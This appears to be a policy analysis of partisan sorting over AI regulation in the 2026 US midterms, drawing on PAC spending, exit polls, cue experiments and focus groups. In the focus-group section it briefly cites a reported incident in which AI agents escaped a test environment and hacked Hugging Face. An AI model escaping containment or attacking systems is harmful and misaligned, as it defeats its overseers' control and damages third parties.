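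Illinois legislators from both parties voted in 2019 to make employers tell applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews. An amendment two years later required employers to report the race of applicants and hires if they relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, although it contained no penalties.

Colorado offers the closest comparison because its legislature considered two AI bills a year apart. In 2021, a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for large changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. In 2022, a bill restricting facial recognition in schools and policing won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and a police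 chiefs' association favored a pause on buying the software. The only witnesses against it were a security industry representative and someone from Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition.

Jacobson and colleagues suggest that the academics and divisions among the software's users helped keep Republicans from uniting against the second bill. That is plausible, but the first bill also regulated private businesses and centered on race, while the second restricted government agencies. Two bills are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

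They warn that early agreement can be a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may accept a weak rule as a first step toward a strong one, and Republicans may accept it because it is weak. By this reasoning, the parties could easily agree that humans must control AI and then divide over licenses, fines or a ban.

The study has little direct evidence on whether concern about AI risk is becoming partisan. All four laws predate ChatGPT, and none concerned catastrophic risk. Jacobson and colleagues also examined only bills that passed, which leaves out any that failed because of party conflict. The study's most useful lesson for AI risk is probably that a new danger with no partisan history can still become partisan because of the rule proposed to address it.

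### What the companies have signalled

Company leaders have sent signals that fit neither party well. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to pace development of its most advanced systems, and Altman said he agreed. Employees of AI companies had already signed an open letter in July. None of these people speaks for a party, and Trump's talk of a hoax put him at odds with executives he had welcomed to the White House.

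OpenAI's leaders have also sent conflicting signals, which would make it hard for a voter to learn the company's view from them. Altman endorsed a slower pace, but Greg Brockman, the company's president, had given $25 million to a political group that wants light regulation. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped plans to give the same amount again after many OpenAI employees objected. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, since someone can want companies to slow down together and still oppose a patchwork of state laws.

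Anthropic's dispute with the administration gave voters a more partisan cue. After the company refused to lift its safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons, Trump ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using its products. This could lead Democrats to trust Anthropic and Republicans to dismiss its warnings. But Democrats and Republicans gave the company almost equal scores in the Harris Poll, so the dispute had not obviously divided opinion by then. Anthropic then signed the White House accord in September alongside its competitors, which made the cue less partisan again.

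### The two super PAC networks

Most AI money in the midterms went through two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The table uses NDTV Profit's figures.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers include | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman | Dario Amodei, other AI safety advocates |
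| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The success rates are weak evidence of which message voters preferred, because Leading the Future backed plenty of candidates in safe seats, many of whom had hardly any record on AI and would have won without its help. Two of its races were undecided when NDTV Profit counted, including one in Mississippi, where the network backed the Republican senator Cindy Hyde-Smith. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* lists her Democratic opponent, Scott Colom, as the senator-elect, so the final total should be 41 or 42.

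The most expensive contest was a primary between Democrats. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, ran for a House seat in Manhattan in June and lost. NDTV Profit suggests that his defeat may have been Leading the Future's highest-profile achievement, and Miller and colleagues write that the industry's money buried him. But Public First spent nearly twice as much for him as its rival spent against him, so outside money alone can't explain his defeat. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that the race took $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries, or 42%. (His total for the race is slightly lower than NDTV Profit's, perhaps because he worked from campaign finance records.)

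Everyone in the race was a Democrat, so voters couldn't learn from the fight over Bores which party stood for AI safety. They could have learned it from the general election, but the networks mostly stayed out. Just before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest late exception was South Carolina, where an allied group supported the Republican senator Darline Graham. Miller and colleagues put the group's spending at $4.8 million, while NDTV Profit put it at more than $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

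Leading the Future and Public First both supported candidates from both parties, which makes sense because most laws need 60 votes in the Senate. Public First is led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic representative, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. It supported Foushee and the Colorado Democrat Manny Rutinel, as well as Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced legislation on evaluating AI for nuclear risks. Leading the Future spent nearly $600,000 on Panetta through its Democratic arm and over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship.

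Candidates funded by the Leading the Future network didn't always agree with its donors. Donalds endorsed state AI rules that the donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's biggest beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids".

The donors lean more Republican than the candidates they backed. Miller and colleagues report that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, primarily to Republican campaigns. In October, the investor Ron Conway, the only Democratic funder Leading the Future had named, said he would not give again. Voters rarely look up who pays for an ad, but Democratic candidates made these donors a campaign theme. The signal that the AI industry is Republican may therefore have come more from its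 opponents than from its advertising.

That cue is incomplete, because people and companies in AI also funded the other side. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, according to Sledge. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit connected with the network, on the condition that the money not be used for elections.

### The exit polls

According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, and large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one locally, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

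Voters who called AI and data centers crucial to their vote backed Democrats by 66% to 31%. HeadTopics gives the split as 67% to 30% and puts this group at 23% of voters. The small difference in the split could come from the adjustments pollsters make as counting continues. If Democrats won about 54% of the national House vote and Republicans about 44%, roughly 28% of Democratic voters and 16% of Republican voters called the issue crucial. The Democratic figure is consistent with CNN's exit poll, in which fewer than 3 in 10 Democratic House voters called it crucial, according to Scripps News. AI and data centers seem to have mattered more to Democratic voters than to Republican ones, though most people in both parties had more pressing concerns.

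CNN found that 57% of voters thought AI would harm society, while NBC found that two-thirds did. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) describes NBC's plan to interview more than 75,000 people at polling places, by phone and online, and CNN's survey appears to have had the same design. With samples that large, chance can't explain a difference of about 10 points.

CNN's results by party fit a national figure of 57% better than one of two-thirds. Among its Democratic House voters, 65% thought AI would mostly hurt society. If they were 54% of the electorate, a national figure of 57% means about 48% of other voters thought the same. That is close to the October ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, in which 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society. A national figure of two-thirds would mean about 69% of other voters expected harm, making them more pessimistic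 than Democratic voters, and hardly any other 2026 poll found that.

NBC probably asked a different question from CNN or counted the answers differently. CNN may have included people who expected AI to make no difference or who skipped the question. If they were about 14% of its sample, CNN's 57% of all voters would be two-thirds of those who took a side (57/86). Confirming this would require both questionnaires. Either way, a majority expected harm, but for comparing the parties, the right baseline for CNN's 65% is CNN's own 57%, not NBC's total.

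### Why the result was not a verdict on AI

Simple arithmetic can make AI look decisive. If Democrats won the House vote by 10 points, about 8 of those points would have come from voters who called AI and data centers crucial, because they made up 23% of the electorate and favored Democrats by 35 points. The other 77% of voters would have split almost evenly.

But that calculation attributes every vote these people cast to AI, even though a voter could call several issues crucial. Scripps News reports that 62% of Democratic House voters called government corruption crucial and 59% said the same of the cost of living. Repeating the calculation for each issue would account for the same lead several times. Many of these voters had also supported Harris in 2024 and would have voted for a Democrat even if nobody had mentioned data centers. Some may have adopted the issue *because* their candidates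 raised it, which would be consistent with Lenz's research.

AI's effect on the result depends on how many people changed their vote because of it, which the exit polls don't show. About 15% of all voters both called the issue crucial and backed a Democrat (0.23 × 0.66). AI added 3 points to the Democratic lead if one in ten of them would otherwise have voted Republican, but only 0.3 points if one in a hundred would have.

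Many other factors could have moved votes. Trump's approval was 38% in CNN's exit poll, and 98% of Democratic House voters disapproved of him. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on the president and found that people who thought the economy was bad, or whose own finances had worsened, favored Democrats. WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026) reports that Democrats regained ground with young, Hispanic, Black and lower-income voters in the AP Voter Poll of over 100,000 voters.

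A swing that broad would have elected many Democrats whatever they said about AI. CBS News reports that Ohio voters who opposed local data centers backed Brown, but he also led among independents and people who rated the economy badly. Democrats gained Senate seats in Kansas, Iowa and North Carolina too. One test of his message would be whether he did better than Democrats on the same Ohio ballot who said little about data centers, though his own popularity could also explain the difference.

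AI was not clearly a weakness for Republicans before the election. According to Rothschild, it was the only area with any good news for them in the September New York Times/Siena poll. Democrats had not won voters' confidence on AI by election day either, since about half of their own House voters told CNN that neither party could handle it better.

Local votes are clearer evidence of opinion about data centers, because a Republican could support a restriction without helping a Democrat. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted to restrict data centers. These votes aren't necessarily evidence of concern about loss of control, since someone who thinks that risk is science fiction could also have voted yes.

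Politicians may still treat the midterms as a verdict on AI. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that her party's AI message "turned off voters" and that talk of beating China had failed. If Republican candidates believe her, they may move away from Trump's position before 2028, and their voters would then hear a message closer to the one Democratic voters hear.

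## Which messengers and coalitions would speed up or slow down sorting

How far Republican voters would follow candidates who broke with Trump on AI depends on how strongly politicians influence people who like them, how long that influence lasts, and whether other people's arguments can be as persuasive. Most experiments on these questions are about issues other than AI.

### How much a leader's position moves voters

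In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt asked Americans in January 2021 about five policies, including foreign aid and single-payer health care. For each policy, they randomly chose some people to see the positions of Trump and Barack Obama, who disagreed on all five. Seeing them moved people toward their own side by about half a point on a 7-point scale. Among the 773 people who took a second survey three days later, about 48% of the effect remained, though the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 84%.

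A typical cue probably has an effect of less than half a point, because Tappin and Hewitt chose policies on which earlier research had found at least moderate effects. They also cite an experiment by Alexander Coppock in which the effect of a weaker cue was gone after ten days. The effects of arguments seem to last longer. In another study they cite, about half the effect of newspaper opinion pieces remained after a month.

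If a cue loses half its effect every three days, about 80% is left after a day and about 20% after a week. A politician voters hear every day can therefore keep their opinions in place much better than one they hear every week. This may explain much of Trump's advantage over Republicans who disagree with him about AI.

Party cues in ordinary news are weaker than many experiments suggest. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, took 70 real articles about political proposals and made a second version of each without the parties' positions. In experiments with 12,177 Americans, including the parties' positions had mostly modest effects on readers' opinions of the proposals.

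The size of a cue's effect also depends on the issue. Tappin (2023), in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, combined earlier data with a new experiment on 34 policies. He estimated that differences between policies alone produce variation in cue effects one-third to two-thirds as large as the variation between published studies. Guisinger and Saunders (2016) argue that, on international issues, the effect depends on how opinion is distributed before people hear the cue. Results for foreign aid are therefore a poor guide to AI, and a cue about data centers may work differently from one about loss of control.

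A warning from Trump would probably have the most effect on Republicans. In *Is it the Message or the Messenger* (2023), Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst played people speeches by Obama and Trump for and against immigration, or recordings of an actor giving the same speeches. The presidents were more persuasive than the actor mainly when they told their own party something it didn't expect.

### Arguments that contradict the leader

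Arguments can still persuade partisans who know that their leader disagrees. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested this with more than 5,000 people who had voted for Trump or Biden. On each policy, participants saw their leader's position, arguments against it, both or neither. The leader's position often had more effect than the arguments, but the arguments persuaded people about as much whether or not they had seen that position. *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* (Brailey and Kelly, 2024) reproduced the result, which also held up under further checks.

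This is encouraging for anyone trying to persuade Republicans about AI risk, but sorting could still happen even if arguments persuade both parties equally well. Suppose Trump's dismissals lower a Republican's concern by 0.5 points on a 7-point scale, and a good argument raises anyone's concern by 0.3 points. A Republican who hears both becomes 0.2 points less concerned, while a Democrat who hears only the argument becomes 0.3 points more concerned, so the gap between them grows by half a point.

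The experiment also showed participants their leader's position without the justifications that partisan media usually supply, according to *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), a summary from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. With those justifications, the leader's side might have done better.

Experiments on Covid-19 vaccines show that endorsements can divide people by party even when information doesn't. *Endorsements vs. information* found that an endorsement from Trump in October 2020 made Republicans more favorable to vaccination and Democrats less so. Information about how well the vaccines worked moved people by similar amounts, from strong Republicans to strong Democrats. By April 2021, endorsements from Obama and Biden put off unvaccinated people in both parties. A famous politician's endorsement can therefore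 backfire even within his own party, at least among people who have already held out for months.

Information may also weaken cues directly. Tappin and McKay's *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* reports two large experiments in which party positions had less influence on people who had read about the policy. Thinking harder made no difference by itself. This is in some tension with the result from Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, because if the effects of cues and arguments simply add up, neither should weaken the other. Perhaps people respond differently to a description of a policy than to a one-sided argument against it. Either way, most voters know very little about proposals such as testing AI systems before release, so party cues could strongly influence their views.

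### Republican messengers on climate change

The best evidence on messengers who contradict their own party comes from research on climate change. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs had people read a Republican senator's denial of climate change, followed in some cases by a correction from scientists, Democrats or other Republicans. UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change* reports that the Republicans' corrections were the most persuasive.

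Republican messengers may have only a small advantage over scientists in persuading other Republicans. In a pilot study, Republicans who read a correction from other Republicans rated the evidence for climate change 1.2 points higher on a 10-point scale than Republicans who read only the denial. Corrections from scientists raised the rating by 0.8 points, and corrections from Democrats raised it by 0.1. Each group contained only about 50 or 60 Republicans, so chance could easily explain the gap between Republican messengers and scientists. A later study, *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues, 2021), was less encouraging.

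Benegal and Scruggs (2018) suggest that Republicans who speak out on climate change may be persuasive partly because they are rare. They are rare because speaking out can end a career. Bob Inglis, a Republican representative from South Carolina, called for action on climate change and lost his primary in 2010.

Researchers later tested Republican-friendly messengers outside the laboratory, using online videos of Inglis and three other speakers: an evangelical scientist, a retired Air Force general and the Republican head of a think tank. According to The Journalist's Resource, they showed the videos for a month in 2019 in randomly chosen zip codes in two competitive congressional districts, then surveyed 1,600 people, half of whom lived in those zip codes. The table shows the share of each party that agreed with two statements.

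| Statement | Republicans, no ads | Republicans, ads | Democrats, no ads | Democrats, ads | Gap, no ads | Gap, ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 33% | 40% | 87% | 93% | +54 | +53 |
| Humans cause it | 19% | 29% | 76% | 85% | +57 | +56 |

The ads seem to have persuaded Republicans without bringing the parties closer, because Democrats moved almost as far. Republicans changed most on whether warming would harm future generations, with 41% agreeing in zip codes that got the ads and 25% in those that didn't. The survey included 540 Republicans, so the margin of error for these differences is about 8 points, and it should be somewhat wider because the researchers assigned whole zip codes rather than individuals. The 7-point difference in the first row could therefore be chance. Nobody measured how long the effects lasted.

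### Focus groups on AI risk

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a message while they listen to it. The script that worked with both sexes and both ideologies went in this order:

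1. problems that exist now, such as lost jobs, data centers, harm to children and loss of privacy;
2. the July attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models;
3. future catastrophes, including people using AI to do great harm or gain control over others, and AI itself threatening humans;
4. specific rules, such as government testing, reports of dangerous incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

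Instead of the second step, the July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found the executives fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. When Engagious replaced their warnings with the story of the attack, the future dangers no longer seemed far-fetched. Most participants had not heard about Hugging Face before, and many were horrified.

If these reactions are typical, quoting company heads widens the gap between left and right, while describing a real incident may not. That would match the vaccine experiments, in which information shifted opinion in both parties but endorsements divided the parties.

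Participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

These findings are useful for writing messages but are weak evidence of what the public would do. Engagious names no sponsor and reports neither the number of participants nor a control group. The August script had other changes too, including an admission that the risk sounds like science fiction, so the Hugging Face story may not be the only reason it did better. People in a focus group also hear one another's reactions, which may influence their own. A rival script about AI's benefits did badly, but the AI industry might have written a better one.

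The randomized experiments on campaign videos and biased chatbots by Jungherr and colleagues and by DiGiuseppe and Robison don't fill this gap. A proper test would show the Hugging Face story to a random half of each party. Suppose the story raised the share of worried Democrats by 10 points and the share of worried Republicans by 5. Researchers would need about 12,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting that 5-point difference, which is expensive but possible. They would also need to interview the same people again weeks later.

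### What different coalitions would signal

An alliance of national populists and labor unions would signal to Republicans that opposing AI companies means defending workers, and to Democrats that their usual allies want rules for AI. Republicans would probably respond better to a politician like Hawley than to the unions. *Converting the “union curious”?* describes an Illinois experiment in which arguments and endorsements in favor of expanding collective bargaining rights didn't raise support, while arguments against lowered it. The alliance could slow sorting over jobs, but members who care mainly about layoffs would have little reason to keep campaigning once they had won protection against layoffs.

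**Religious conservatives and child-safety groups** can give both parties the same cue, that AI companies endanger children. Toscano and Stone found that Trump voters and Harris voters both liked candidates who would make the companies liable for harming children. Many voters are also already uneasy about AI. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, 36% of voters called it "a big threat" and 35% called it "concerning". Of the coalitions here, this one is probably the most likely to keep general concern about AI from becoming identified with Democrats. But Congress could satisfy it with a chatbot law that does nothing about loss of control.

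**Security hawks** who worry about China and terrorism can tell Republicans that controlling AI is a matter of national defense. The wording may matter. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports that Kara Frederick, a former Heritage Foundation official who became a special assistant to Trump, considered the term "AI safety" poisoned but didn't want a "Wild West" in AI. After Trump's election, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI *Security* Institute but kept its basic aims.

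The security message can also become an argument for building AI faster. In the Engagious groups, conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips, and some conservative men feared that the United States would restrain itself while China did not. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, so fear of China need not lead people to support a race. But Trump uses the same fear to argue for racing, and Republicans hear him more often than they hear the case for an agreement.

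**Opponents of data centers** send different partisan signals depending on who leads the campaign. Neighbors who complain about noise and electricity bills don't signal a party, while national environmental groups and Bernie Sanders signal that the cause is Democratic. That signal can lead a Republican to dismiss an issue. Inglis told The Christian Science Monitor (*GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*) that he had once dismissed climate change because all he knew about it was that Al Gore wanted action.

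Local officials could keep data centers a local issue, but their agreement on data centers may not extend to AI regulation. According to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Republican officials in 2022 and 2023 supported government regulation of AI less than Democratic officials did, even though Republican voters were more worried than Democratic voters at the time. National environmental groups would probably speed up sorting more than any other coalition considered here if they took up the data-center fight.

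**AI companies that pay for regulation.** The July focus groups suggest that conservatives don't find a company credible when it asks for rules on its own products, even though the rules could cost it money. A skeptic can suspect the company of wanting rules that only large firms can afford. Anthropic's dispute with Trump gives Republicans another reason to discount its warnings. Public First supports candidates from both parties, but it spent the most on a race in which it backed a Democrat. Company money can keep Republican legislators in the coalition while company spokespeople drive Republican voters away, so the companies may help most by funding messengers whom conservatives already trust, though that could backfire if voters learned who was paying.

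### Statements with signers from both sides

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signers included Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who served in the Obama and Biden administrations.

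The full list of signers is a clear signal to voters that the issue belongs to neither party, but few people read lists of signatures. Republicans have a reason to support the statement if they hear about it from Bannon, and a reason to be suspicious if they hear that Rice signed it. The effect of one cue probably fades within days, so the statement can slow sorting only if each side's signers keep promoting it to their own followers.

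A 2026 declaration on the Human Statement website covers more topics, including human control, concentrated power, children, privacy and legal responsibility for harm. *AI Principles* (2026), a February poll of 1,004 likely voters, measured support for its ideas. When asked to choose between a summary of the principles and an argument for moving fast with few rules, 80% chose the principles and 10% chose moving fast. A ban on superintelligence like the one in the October statement had 69% support, and 24% were unsure.

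The 80% figure alone doesn't show that most Republicans agreed. Republicans were 37% of the sample, and 20% of the sample either chose speed or weren't sure. If all of that 20% had been Republicans, only 46% of Republicans would have chosen the principles. For the superintelligence ban, the same calculation gives a minimum of 16%. Given other polls, Republican support was probably much higher than these minimums. The declaration's breadth is also a weakness, because people can agree with it to protect children and then leave the coalition when it turns to superintelligence.

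### Whether bipartisanship is worth its price

Some advocates of AI regulation think the issue must stay bipartisan. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) bases its appeal mainly on agreement between the parties. If voters come to associate the issue with Democrats, Republican politicians will have a reason to oppose rules that many of their voters now support.

Other advocates answer that an issue gets little attention unless a party owns it, because that party then campaigns on it, holds hearings about it and looks bad if it does nothing. Keeping Republican support may also mean accepting rules too weak to matter, the "pseudo-consensus" that Jacobson and colleagues describe.

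The Senate's rules favor the first group on federal law. A minority can block a vote on most bills with a filibuster, and ending one takes 60 votes. A party with 54 senators would need six more from the other side, unless it changed the rules. Until January 2029, a bill also needs Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but Senate rules largely limit them to taxes and spending. Such a bill could pay for government testing of AI, but probably couldn't stop a company from releasing a system that failed the tests.

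The same rules help a single party that only wants to block a bill. Forty-one senators can stop an ordinary bill that preempts state AI laws, and a party that controls a state's government can pass AI laws there on its own. If AI risk became a Democratic issue, Democrats could therefore protect existing state laws and pass new ones in places like New York, but this would do much less to help pass a national rule on the most advanced systems.

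Climate bills have failed in the Senate under both strategies, bipartisan sponsorship and reliance on one party. In 2003, a bill to limit emissions sponsored by Republican John McCain and Democrat Joe Lieberman lost by 43 votes to 55. By 2009, when the House passed a climate bill, the issue had become mainly a Democratic cause. Democrats then held 60 Senate seats for several months, which neither party had managed since the 1970s, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

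In 2022 Democrats used budget reconciliation to pass a major climate law without any Republican votes, which supports the claim that one party's ownership of an issue can produce a law. But in 2025 Republicans used the same procedure to cut back many of the law's tax credits. This should worry anyone relying on one party to control AI, because a safety rule that lasts only three years might do little good if the dangerous systems come later.

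The clearest bipartisan success was a narrower measure, a treaty amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, the powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The Senate approved it in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favor. American manufacturers supported it because they were ready to sell the replacements. Required testing or incident reports for AI might attract a similar majority if several leading companies wanted them. A ban on more powerful systems looks more like the climate bills of 2003 and 2009, which would have imposed large costs on industries that could fight back.

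The choice also depends on how soon the danger might arrive. Even if Democrats make AI risk their issue, they can't pass a binding federal law before 2029 unless Trump or many Republicans in Congress agree to it. Someone who expects AI systems to become uncontrollable within two years therefore needs Republican votes now, even for a modest law. Someone who expects to have ten years can more reasonably accept some sorting if it means one party keeps the issue on the agenda, provided that party's laws can survive the next change of government.
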